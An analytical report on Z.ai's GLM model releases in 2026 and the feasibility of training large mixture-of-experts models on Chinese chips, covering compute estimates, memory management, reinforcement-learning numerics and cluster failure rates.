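GLM-5.3-Flash, released in late August, must have needed substantial training of its own. It has 300 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, and uses a different form of attention. It is also the first model in the GLM-5 series that Z.ai describes as natively multimodal, meaning it learned from images as well as text from early in training. Z.ai may have reused parts of an older model, but it couldn't have just continued training the January base.

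*Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026) reports that the model runs on 100,000 Chinese chips, although the headline could suggest that it was trained on them. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) also covers only serving. After the public test, Z.ai concluded that Chinese chips could meet the "inference demands" of leading models. Z.ai did not disclose the make of the chips.

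The model would have been a better choice than GLM-5 for a first large training run on Chinese chips. It has 18 billion active parameters to GLM-5's 40 billion, so training it on the same number of tokens would take 45% as much computation. It also needs less than half the memory. But Z.ai promoted the model largely on its use of Chinese chips and still mentioned them only for serving, which suggests that it trained the model at least partly on other hardware.

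### GLM-5.4

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November (罗, 2026, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*). It is Z.ai's first flagship model to use a Loop Transformer, which sends each token through the same group of layers several times. This makes the model effectively deeper without adding parameters. Shortly before the release, *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (快科技, 2026) put its size at just over 700 billion parameters. Z.ai compares its abilities to those of models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

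The loops reduce memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. If every layer ran twice, each token would take twice as many operations, and chips that hold different experts would have to exchange data twice as often. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter would then be too low for GLM-5.4.

It isn't clear whether Z.ai pretrained GLM-5.4 from scratch. The model is similar in size to the January base, so Z.ai could have rebuilt that base with loops and trained it further, much as the GLM-5 Team switched it to sparse attention. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that, according to a member of Z.ai's operations team, the company had spent three months scaling up both the model's size and the looped design. Z.ai had not yet published a full technical description.

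Those three months began around late August, after the new data center had reportedly started operating, so GLM-5.4 is the first flagship model for which Z.ai could have done most of the new training there. But Z.ai does not seem to have disclosed where it trained the model, or on which chips, either in the launch announcement or when it opened the model to outside developers on 2 December, which IT之家 covered in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

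### The next GLM models

*智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.ai's managers expect to release GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the January base. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a single copy would take 48 terabytes of memory, as much as 750 Ascend 910Bs have. Tang said in August that Z.ai would enlarge its next base while limiting the active parameters. The computation per token would then grow much less than the memory, but the experts would be spread over more chips, making the network between them more important.

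In *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*, the investor commentator 郭 (2026) makes the most direct claim that Z.ai is preparing such a run on Chinese chips. The post describes a separate team of more than 150 people at Z.ai who are rewriting CUDA kernels, rebuilding the software that divides up training, and trying to match the accuracy they get on Nvidia chips. 郭 also repeats a rumor that Z.ai, DeepSeek and others plan to train models of 5 trillion parameters on Chinese chips.

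The post cites only unnamed people, and 郭 calls the rumor unconfirmed. 郭 says the team's goal is to train the next generation of models on these chips in earnest, rather than only demonstrate that it can work. If this account of the team is right, it implies that Z.ai was not yet routinely training large models on Chinese chips by early November.

Z.ai raised about $5 billion in September and plans to spend some of it on adapting Chinese chips and writing kernels for them, as 可 (2026) reports in *智谱约50亿美元融资落定 加码下一代GLM基础模型、完全自训练及算力基建*. About 60% of the money is for the next GLM base model, its training methods, and computing for training and inference, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. Z.ai also intends to improve the connections within its clusters, which matters more for training than for serving. But it wants computing from varied sources, so the plan doesn't commit it to training only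 on Chinese chips.

The money will also fund what Z.ai calls "fully self training", in which each GLM model trains in environments that its predecessor built. The older model would generate data, attempt tasks and write the programs that check the results. Most of this work is inference, so Z.ai's Chinese serving chips could do a growing share of training even if the parameter updates stayed on Nvidia chips.

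No public source links any of these runs by name to the 1-gigawatt data center. The closest is 证券时报's *智谱1GW算力、顶尖Infra相继落子 下一代布局渐明*, in which unnamed analysts said in July that the site would supply computing for large-scale training.

The table lists what is public about each model as of early December 2026. "Undisclosed" means that Z.ai has made no known public statement about the chips.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Parameters | Chips for training | Chips for serving | Source |
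|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | January | 16 billion | Huawei Ascend, starting from a language model probably trained on Nvidia | Undisclosed | TMTPost, eWeek |
| GLM-5 | February | 744 billion | Undisclosed; probably mainly Nvidia | Adapted to seven Chinese makes | *GLM-5* |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Spring | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | *GLM-5V-Turbo* |
| GLM-5.1 | Spring | About 745 billion | Same base as GLM-5; later stages undisclosed | Undisclosed | 每经网 |
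| GLM-5.2 | June | About 750 billion | Same base as GLM-5; later stages undisclosed | Adapted to Ascend, Moore Threads, MetaX and others | 东方财富网 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 753 billion | Same base as GLM-5; later stages undisclosed | Undisclosed | ChinaTechNews |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 300 billion | Undisclosed | Chinese chips of undisclosed make | Yicai Global |
| GLM-5.4 | November | Just over 700 billion, unconfirmed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 快科技, TechNode |
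| GLM-5.5 | Expected in December | About 3 trillion | Undisclosed | Not yet released | 吕 |

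## How fast does a GLM-type model train on 10,000 chips?

Z.ai has not published the speed of any large training run on Chinese chips. The closest public measurement comes from BaGuaLu-2, a research system that trained a GLM-derived model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 chips, which were probably Chinese. The chips together sustained about 2 quintillion useful operations per second. At that speed, GLM-5's main training would take about 39 days.

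### The BaGuaLu-2 test

*BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo et al., 2026) describes software for training mixture-of-experts models on very large clusters. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, based its test models on the GLM family and adjusted the dimensions to suit the chips. The smallest model has 188 billion parameters and ran on 128 chips. The largest has 256 experts per layer, sends each token to six of them and uses 35 billion parameters per token. GLM-5 also has 256 experts per layer and uses 40 billion parameters per token, but it has 80 layers, while the test models have 32.

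The cluster has 1,536 servers with eight chips each. Each chip has 64 gigabytes of memory and can perform up to 480 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips in the same server exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second. Between servers, the eight chips share four links of 400 gigabits per second, or 25 gigabytes per second for each chip. The team spread the largest model's experts over 128 chips, or at least 16 servers, so most tokens had to cross the slower links to reach their experts.

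On all 12,288 chips, the system sustained 2.012 EFLOPS, or 2.012 quintillion useful operations per second. Zhai and colleagues report this as an MFU of 35%, though the cluster's combined peak of 5.90 EFLOPS puts it at 34.1%. The average over all cluster sizes was 32.9%, so the chips did not become less efficient as the cluster grew. The larger models had some advantage in this comparison, because most of them use more parameters per token, which gives each chip more arithmetic to do between data exchanges.

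Intel has run a similar test on its own hardware. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, trained a 220-billion-parameter model on the Aurora supercomputer. They also used 12,288 devices, each half of an Intel GPU, and each device ran at about 90% of the speed measured with 384. So a cluster of this size can work well without Nvidia chips, at least for the length of a test. Neither team trained a finished model on its largest cluster. Intel's researchers stopped training the 220-billion-parameter model at 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train GLM-5, and the BaGuaLu-2 team reported only speed.

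### Whose chips were they?

Zhai and colleagues don't name Z.ai or the chip maker. They call the hardware only "our vendor's GPU" and don't say where it is. The team has some links to Z.ai, though. The author list of GLM-4.5, Z.ai's flagship model of 2025, includes an "M. Zhai" and a "J. Zhai", who may be Mingshu Zhai and Jidong Zhai of the BaGuaLu-2 team. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, also worked with Jidong Zhai on the first BaGuaLu, which ran on a Chinese supercomputer in 2022. The new test may therefore have been useful to Z.ai, but nothing connects it to the 1-gigawatt data center.

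The published specifications rule out several chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B has the right amount of memory and links of 392 gigabytes per second, but it peaks at only about 400 trillion operations per second, according to the third-party estimates in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The same source puts Hygon's K100-AI at 192 trillion. The first Ascend 910 peaks at 320 trillion and has at most half the 910B's memory, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

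The best public match is Hygon's BW1000. In December 2025 the Chinese server maker Sugon, a large shareholder in Hygon, showed scaleX, a cluster of 10,240 accelerators with a total of more than 5 EFLOPS, according to 李 (2025), in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*. That is about 490 trillion operations per second per accelerator, close to the 480 trillion in the test. The cluster's network, scaleFabric, also runs at 400 gigabits per second. Sugon did not name the accelerator or the number format behind the total. But *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations on CPU/DCU Heterogeneous Clusters* (2026) describes another Sugon machine that uses scaleFabric with BW1000s, which have 64 gigabytes of memory each. Neither source gives the BW1000's 16-bit peak, so this match is only a reasonable guess.

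### Why training runs out of memory

As a chip processes a batch of text, it stores many intermediate results, called activations, which it needs later to compute the gradients. Engineers can divide the parameters evenly among the chips, and the parameters take up a constant amount of memory, but the memory for activations depends on how many tokens each chip receives. In the largest BaGuaLu-2 model, each chip holds only a couple of experts per layer, so a chip whose experts receive many tokens has to store far more activations than other chips.

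In 97.1% of training iterations, the busiest experts received less than 1.2 times the average load. In the other 2.9%, tokens were concentrated on a few experts, with loads of up to 2.6 times the average. This imbalance is most dangerous when a chip processes several small batches in a row before the first gradients come back, because the activations from all of them accumulate in memory.

Developers already steer tokens away from busy experts, but they base these corrections on earlier batches and can't account for what the next one contains. To show that the text itself causes the crowding, Zhai and colleagues recorded which experts two trained models, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, used during programming tasks. The busiest expert in a given layer differed between areas such as data analysis and web design. This was true of both models, even though they balance their experts in different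 ways. A training batch with a lot of one kind of text will therefore overload some experts, and better balancing is unlikely to prevent this completely.

With ordinary software, an operator has to choose between training faster and avoiding out-of-memory crashes. The team measured a cautious setting and a faster one with a 423-billion-parameter model on 512 chips. The cautious setting discards nearly all activations and recomputes them when needed. It never ran out of memory, but its MFU was 24.6%. The faster setting keeps more activations and reached 30.0%, but it ran out of memory in the crowded iterations. Each crash required a 284-second restart, as long as 16 normal iterations. Most of that time was spent reconnecting the chips and preparing their kernels.

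If the operator kept the faster setting and every crowded iteration crashed, there would be 29 crashes in 1,000 iterations, or about one every ten minutes. The restarts would take as long as 29 × 16 = 464 iterations, so completing 1,000 iterations would take as long as 1,464 iterations without crashes. The average MFU would fall to 30.0 ÷ 1.464, or about 20%, well below that of the cautious setting. The faster setting gives a higher average MFU only if fewer than about 1.4% of iterations crash. The real threshold is lower, because the 284 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a crash and respond.

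### How BaGuaLu-2 avoids the crashes

BaGuaLu-2 adjusts its use of memory for each small batch, so it can run fast most of the time and save memory when tokens crowd together. It has three ways to save memory, and it can use a different one for each operation in a layer:

- **Recomputing** discards an activation and calculates it again later, which costs arithmetic. It suits cheap operations such as normalization, which rescales a layer's values.
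- **Offloading** copies the activation to the server's main memory and fetches it back later, which costs data transfers. It suits matrix multiplications, which are expensive to repeat.
- **Quantizing** stores the activation with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which costs two conversions and some precision.

Before each batch, the software divides the free memory among the batches still to come. It then applies the change that would save the most memory and repeats this until the batch fits. It also checks for conflicts between changes and skips any that would be counterproductive. For example, if the router uses data in 32 bits and an expert uses the same data in 8, quantizing would leave two copies in memory instead of one.

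The router's choices are not known in advance, so a batch can still turn out larger than planned. The software then gives the next batches less memory. If even the current batch doesn't fit, it switches to recomputing everything in the expert layer. It can make this switch after the router has assigned the tokens but before the experts have processed them.

Saving memory takes time, but BaGuaLu-2 overlaps much of that work with computation by processing several batches at once. While a chip's arithmetic units are busy with one batch, the chip can send another batch's tokens to their experts or copy activations to main memory. Planning all this takes less than 10 milliseconds of each iteration, which lasts more than 18 seconds. The software's predictions of memory use were off by 1.56% on average.

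BaGuaLu-2 was 14% faster on average than Megatron-Kuai and 13% faster than AdaPipe, two existing systems for saving memory in training. During the crowded iterations it was 28% faster. These numbers include restart time. The team also added the parts of the system one at a time to measure the gain from each. Most of the gain had little to do with crowded experts, since choosing a method for each operation increased speed by 16% and hiding the extra work by another 13%, while adapting to each batch increased it by only 5%.

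Both competitors were designed for models without experts, and the team had to adapt them. The gain over Z.ai's own software could be smaller. *GLM-5* reports that Z.ai already copied activations to main memory during other work and recomputed some of them when training GLM-5.

### GLM-5 at the same speed

Training GLM-5's base model takes 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which at 2.012 EFLOPS would take 3.4 million seconds, or about 39 days. With 10,000 of the same chips, each running at the same speed, it would take 48 days. At the cautious setting's MFU of 24.6%, the 12,288 chips would take about 55 days.

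These estimates are minimums. GLM-5 has two and a half times as many layers as the test models, so its tokens travel to experts and back far more often. More layers can slow training even when the amount of arithmetic stays about the same. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's TeleChat team, compared two designs for a 285-billion-parameter model on Ascend 910C chips. The one with 45 layers trained about 10% faster than the one with 60.

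The rule of six operations per parameter also leaves out the arithmetic that attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones. For short texts, this arithmetic is small. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with Nvidia chips, it is about 2% of the total. But GLM-5 also trained on texts of up to 200,000 tokens. By a rough count, the average token in a 128,000-token document needs about four times as much arithmetic for attention as for everything else. If every GLM-5 training text had filled the maximum length for its stage, attention would have added about ten days. The actual increase is smaller because many documents are short.

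Longer texts also make the chips less efficient. BaGuaLu-2's MFU fell as the sequence length rose from 4,096 tokens to 8,192 and then 16,384, because the activations took up more memory.

The 39 days cover only the base model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come afterwards, and chips usually spend much more of their time idle in these stages. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, gives an average MFU of 21% for pretraining, 8% for mid-training and less than 10% for everything after that. The estimate also leaves out trial runs, restarts to fix mistakes, and hardware failures, which are common on clusters of this size.

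Even with these additions, 10,000 chips of this kind could probably train a base model like GLM-5 within a few months. At the 1-gigawatt data center, software speed and reliability are more likely to limit training than the electricity supply.

### MFU on Ascend and Nvidia chips

Other published runs on Chinese chips have reached a similar MFU. Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% MFU, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an existing model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. Its engineers started with public software that reached 11.67% and raised this to 34.22%, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

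Results on Nvidia chips vary more. Beam's pretraining ran at 21% on B300s, or 18% including the slow period after each restart. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes 38% to 43% for Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3.1 on H100s, but Llama 3.1 is not a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Design | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-1041B-A35B, a test model | MoE | 12,288 of an unnamed make | 34–35% | Zhai and colleagues |
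| Pangu Ultra MoE | MoE | About 6,000 Huawei Ascend | 30.0% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, further training | MoE | Huawei Ascend 910C | 11.7% before tuning, 34.2% after | *SLAI T-Rex* |
| Beam | MoE | Nvidia B300 | 21%, or 18% with restarts | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Llama 3.1 | No experts | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% | *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* |

A chip with a lower MFU can still be faster. The chips in the BaGuaLu-2 test each performed about 164 trillion useful operations per second. Beam's B300s each performed about 470 trillion, despite using a smaller share of their 2,250 trillion peak. About 4,300 B300s at Beam's MFU would match the whole 12,288-chip cluster. Very fast chips are harder to keep busy, because their memory and network have to deliver data faster.

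Small differences in MFU mean little because developers calculate it in different ways. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a report on training software for Ascend, uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second per chip for a machine built from 910Cs. The usual figure for a 910C is about 780 trillion. The lower number probably refers to one of the two processors inside each 910C, but two of them still add up to only 706 trillion. An MFU of 31% based on a peak of 780 trillion becomes 34% with a peak of 706 trillion, although the chips do the same work.

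Models with experts usually have a lower MFU than those without, because they spend time exchanging tokens between chips and reading many experts' parameters from memory, which doesn't count as useful arithmetic. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites a measurement in which communication took up 32% of one such model's training time and MFU fell from 32.5% to 27.9%.

MoE models can still be cheaper to train. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a product of two ratios:

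chip-hours (MoE ÷ dense) = operations needed (MoE ÷ dense) × useful speed (dense ÷ MoE)

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If an MoE model needs a quarter of the operations a dense model needs to reach the same quality, but runs at half the useful speed, it takes half the chip-hours (¼ × 2 = ½).

In the Shenzhen team's measurements of a GLM-type model on Ascend, the chips spent 52% of their working time on communication before tuning. Exchanges between experts accounted for only 7.6% of the total, because the 910Cs were in a machine with very fast links. Most of the communication time went to combining partial results and passing data from one group of layers to the next.

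Sparse attention was a bigger problem. It took about a quarter of the remaining time, more than all the large matrix multiplications combined. The chips ran those multiplications efficiently, but in sparse attention they spent most of the time collecting scattered data from memory. GLM-5 uses a similar kind of attention, which Z.ai added after most of the pretraining. It would therefore have had little effect on the 39-day estimate, but it affects all the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

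### Numerical agreement in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model should give each token nearly the same probability. Otherwise, the model trains on tokens that the version running on the training chips would not have chosen.

In GLM-5's training on reasoning tasks, Z.ai checked this with a mismatch ratio for every token:

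ρ = probability on the training chips ÷ probability on the rollout chips

If ρ was between ½ and 2, the software multiplied the token's effect on the update by ρ. Otherwise it ignored the token. For example, if the rollout chips computed a probability of 10% for a token and the training chips computed 6%, ρ would be 0.6 and the token would count 60% as much. If the training chips computed 4%, ρ would be 0.4 and the software would ignore the token.

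Two chips can get different results from the same calculation without either being faulty, because chips round after each step and the result depends on the order of the steps. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the next numbers after 256 are 258 and 260. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and so does adding another 1. But if a chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Chips usually add with more precision than this, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale in large sums.

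Most such differences are harmless, but a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can send a token to a different expert. GLM-5's attention also uses scores to select earlier tokens, an operation called top-k. When Z.ai tried top-k kernels whose results could vary from run to run, training collapsed and the model's output became much less varied within a few steps, according to *GLM-5*. Z.ai changed the kernel and also stopped training the component that scores the tokens.

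Another solution would be to record every selection during the rollout and reuse it in training. Some developers do this for experts, but it's impractical for GLM-5's attention, which selects 2,048 tokens in each of about 80 layers for every token the model processes. At four bytes per selected token, the record would take up roughly 650 kilobytes per processed token, or 65 gigabytes for a rollout of 100,000 tokens. A record of the experts is 256 times smaller if the model uses eight per layer.

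Mixing makes of chip would probably make the disagreement worse. A kernel that always gives the same result on an Nvidia chip may consistently give a different one on an Ascend chip, because the two divide up their sums differently. The number formats can also differ. Z.ai generated rollouts for GLM-5 in FP8, which it could not do on the Ascend 910B or 910C. For 4-bit numbers, Z.ai wrote a single kernel that gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and serving. Doing the same for every important operation on two makes of chip would be much more work and would probably slow both chips down.

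Training on agent tasks leaves even less room for error. The rollouts take so long that the model may have changed several times before they finish. Z.ai therefore compares the current model's probability for each token with the one recorded during the rollout, and ignores the token if the two are too far apart. Both changes to the model and differences between the chips can widen this gap, so the more the chips' results differ, the fewer changes to the model Z.ai can tolerate before it has to throw away data.

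Researchers have already used different types of chips together to train a single model. *H2* (2025) describes training on more than 1,000 chips of several types, and *HAPMoE* (2026) covers MoE models on up to 32 chips, including combinations of Nvidia's H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. But these experiments are mainly about speed, such as how to give slower chips less work. They don't show that rollouts from one make of chip are good enough for reinforcement learning on another. Pretraining has no rollout probabilities to match, and small rounding errors tend to average out over millions of tokens.

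China Telecom also runs rollouts and updates on separate chips, but it avoids the problem because all of them are Ascend chips. It built its training system around Ascend and used it to train a 29-billion-parameter model. Using Chinese chips for both jobs would likewise make the results easier to match for Z.ai, although it would then need fast and reliable training software for those chips. If Z.ai kept Nvidia chips for the updates, the share of tokens it had to ignore would show how much efficiency it lost by mixing chips. Z.ai has not published that share for any GLM model.

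## How often does a run on 10,000 chips fail, and how is it kept going?

Z.ai does not appear to have published a failure rate or uptime figure for any of its clusters, including any at the 1-gigawatt data center. If its chips failed as often as those in Meta's Llama 3 run, training on 10,000 of them would stop about every five hours. A run can continue despite these stops if software restarts it within minutes. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips for over a month.

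### Why larger clusters stop more often

Because a single failed chip can stop a whole pretraining run, the time between stops shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, as long as failures are independent:

time between stops = average time for one chip to cause a stop ÷ number of chips

If each chip causes a stop once every 50,000 hours, or about six years, a run on 10,000 chips stops every 5 hours and a run on 100,000 chips stops every half hour.

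The 50,000-hour figure is close to Meta's when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024. That run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours, which is one per 51,000 chip-hours. The count includes failures in the network, other server parts and software as well as chips, so the figure isn't the lifetime of a chip.

Other companies' reported failure rates vary widely. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance. But the clusters differ in size, and companies count different things. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), for example, covers 504 Nvidia B200s over 55 days but counts only faults that Nvidia's driver reports, such as memory errors and chips that drop out of a server.

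Network failures alone can stop runs frequently. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips. If each link between a server and a switch lasted five years on average, the first job failure would come in less than half an hour.

Training GLM-5's base model on 10,000 chips like those in the BaGuaLu-2 test would take at least 48 days, as estimated in the previous section. At one stop every five hours, a 48-day run would stop about 230 times.

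### How often to save a checkpoint

After a stop, training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, and repeats everything done since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but take time themselves. John Young published the standard formula for the best compromise in 1974:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between stops)

The formula balances the time spent saving against the work lost to failures. If a save takes one minute and the interval is 20 minutes, saving adds 5% to the training time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so each one wastes about 10 minutes of work. The total time lost is lowest when saving and failures waste equal amounts.

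If a run on 10,000 chips stops every 300 minutes and each save takes one minute, the interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 300), or about 24 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then each take about 4% of the run's time, for a total of 8%. For 100,000 chips, the interval shrinks to about 8 minutes and the total rises to 26%.

The table also shows what happens if a save takes only five seconds and if each restart takes five minutes. The formula is approximate and less accurate when the losses are large.

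| Chips | Time between stops | Best interval, one-minute saves | Loss, one-minute saves | Loss, five-second saves | Loss, five-second saves and five-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 24 minutes | 8% | 2% | 4% |
| 50,000 | 1 hour | 11 minutes | 18% | 5% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% | 7% | 24% |

Less reliable chips stop a run more often, as a larger cluster does. If Z.ai's chips caused stops four times as often as Meta's, the share of time lost to saving and redoing work would double to 16% on 10,000 chips, assuming each save takes one minute. The time spent on restarts would quadruple.

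### Faster saves and restarts

A checkpoint for a model like GLM-5 takes roughly 10 terabytes, including the training algorithm's data. Writing it to storage in one minute requires about 170 gigabytes per second. But if 10,000 chips share the work, each saves only about 1 gigabyte, which it can copy to its server's main memory in well under a second. Training then continues while the servers write the data to storage. A server that fails loses what is in its memory, so operators also need a recent copy on another server.

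When checkpoints save quickly, most of the remaining lost time comes from restarts. After a hardware failure, staff or software have to detect the problem, find the faulty part, replace the server, reconnect the chips and load the checkpoint. In the BaGuaLu-2 test, restarts after memory overflows took almost five minutes even though no hardware had to be replaced.

Automation greatly shortens recovery, especially with new hardware. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system for training on "early-life" accelerators, which are new and immature. Jobs ran on about 1,700 to 2,100 of them from March to August 2025. In March, operators did every recovery by hand, taking 2.52 hours on average. By July, after they had automated fault detection and recovery, each recovery took less than 10 minutes on average.

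In the GLM-5 example, recovering manually from 230 stops at the March speed would add 24 days to a 48-day run. At 10 minutes per stop, recovery would add less than two days. When Meta trained OPT-175B, an early large model, handling failures took up 56% of the actual training time, according to the survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

Spare servers let a run restart without waiting for repairs. *ReviveMoE* also cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% per month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are per server, a 10,000-chip cluster with eight chips per server would lose 25 to 63 of its 1,250 servers in a month. If repairs take two weeks, 12 to 29 servers would be out for repair at any time, so the operator would need spare servers equal to 1% to 2% of the cluster.

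Partial restarts save more time because the healthy servers keep their programs and data, and only the replacement has to start from nothing. Alternatively, the run can continue on the surviving hardware, as in the *Leto* (2026) system. If a cluster trains 50 identical copies of a model and one copy loses a chip, the other 49 can continue at about 98% of the original speed.

The copies can also replace lost data, since they all hold the same parameters. But to save memory, developers often split the training algorithm's data among the copies, so that each chip holds a unique piece. The *GLM-5* report describes splitting the gradients and the training algorithm's work this way. A partial restart would therefore need an extra copy of some data.

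### Slow chips and wrong results

A chip that slows down can waste more time than one that fails. If it takes 20% longer to do its work, the whole run can take 20% longer, which wastes four hours a day. *MCCL* reports that such slowdowns can last for thousands of training steps and are harder to detect than crashes.

Chips can also compute wrong results without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in its Llama 3 run to such errors, and that Google estimated they happened every week or two while training Gemini. Heavy training can trigger defects that factory tests missed. If the errors have already spread to the latest checkpoint, restarting from it doesn't help, and the operator may have to go back to an older one.

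A few machines often cause many of the failures. Lockwood's *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters* notes that network links contributed heavily to job failures at Meta, but that many of these failures came from a few servers during a short period. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. It describes excluding those machines from large runs and checking the rest before training, and reports 99% effective training time on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

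### Meituan's run on more than 50,000 Chinese chips

The largest training run that a company has reported on Chinese chips produced Meituan's LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 48 billion of them active per token, which Meituan released on 30 June 2026. Meituan hasn't named the chips, but they were Huawei Ascends, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). The business magazine Caijing reports in *揭秘美团“龙猫”* (2026) that the chips went into mass production in the second half of 2023, so they may have been Ascend 910Bs.

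Pretraining on more than 35 trillion tokens had "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes", according to the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*. (A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction errors.) Some hardware must have failed during the run, so this probably means that the team never had to go back to a much older checkpoint because the training itself had gone wrong.

Meituan reduced the daily failure rate by more than 70% through better handling of communication errors, automatic recovery and the ability to add or remove chips during the run, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the final rate could be higher or lower than Meta's. Automatic recovery doesn't prevent chips from breaking, so Meituan probably counted interruptions to the job rather than broken parts.

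The run seems to have lost little time to stops. Meituan reported a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, at which 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. The run lasted "more than a month", though both figures are rounded.

If the 50,000 chips had failed as often as Meta's, the run would have stopped about 840 times in 35 days. Restarts of five minutes each would have taken about three days in total, but restarts of two and a half hours each would have taken longer than the training itself. Caijing reports that Meituan's system could find, isolate and replace a faulty chip or server within minutes without interrupting the overall run.

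Meituan also checked for wrong results. It wrote kernels that always give the same output for the same input, so a difference between two runs points to a fault. Its most compute-heavy kernels check for flipped bits. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account, adds that the team stress-tested repaired network links before using them again.

All of this evidence comes from Meituan or people close to it, and no outsider has verified the reliability figures. But Meituan released another model, LongCat-2.5, on 2 November and again reported training it entirely on Chinese chips (秦, 2026, *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*).

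### Other clusters of Chinese chips

DIGITIMES (2026) reports a daily failure rate of 0.03% for a large cluster in Shenzhen, based on the project's own metrics. If 0.03% of the chips fail each day, a 10,000-chip cluster would have one failure every eight hours. If the figure instead refers to servers with eight chips each, there would be one every two to three days. Either would be better than Meta's rate of one every five hours, but Meta counted interruptions from all causes, and the Shenzhen figure may leave out software faults.

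赵 (2026) reports in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* that another project in Shenzhen, the further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs described in the previous section, completed more than 1,500 steps without interruption. The number of steps alone is weak evidence of reliability. If the project had used 1,000 chips and each step had taken two minutes, the run would have lasted 50 hours and, at Meta's failure rate, stopped only once on average.

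Several other companies have clusters of more than 10,000 Chinese chips. 数智前线 lists 34,000 of Baidu's own Kunlun chips, which Baidu used to train versions of its Ernie model, and a 30,000-chip Ascend project at the speech-technology company iFlytek. These projects show that long runs on such clusters are possible, but 数智前线 doesn't report how often the runs failed.

### Reported difficulties

An unnamed person in the industry told 赵 that clusters of Chinese chips are not very stable in training and that missing kernels and immature software are a major bottleneck. Meituan's experience training LongCat-2.0 supports this. The company dealt with 33 communication bugs and 57 kernel problems during the training, according to Caijing. Most software faults stay fixed once engineers have found them, whereas hardware failures continue throughout a cluster's life, so a company's first large run on a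 new chip is likely to be its least reliable.

Meituan had time to find these faults. Caijing reports that the company decided in July 2023 to train on Chinese chips, completed its first training test in early 2024, and trained a 450-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips later that year. Engineers from the chip maker worked at Meituan's offices. iFlytek needed even more help. According to 数智前线, Huawei assigned several hundred people to their joint project, with more than 1,000 engineers on site at the peak.

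DeepSeek reportedly gave up on an early attempt to train a new model on Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the company could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers at its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei appears to have publicly confirmed or denied this. 数智前线, citing other media, writes that DeepSeek also trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and suggests that it may have wanted to save time and use the software it already had. So the choice of Nvidia for V4 isn't clear evidence that Ascend chips were still too unreliable.

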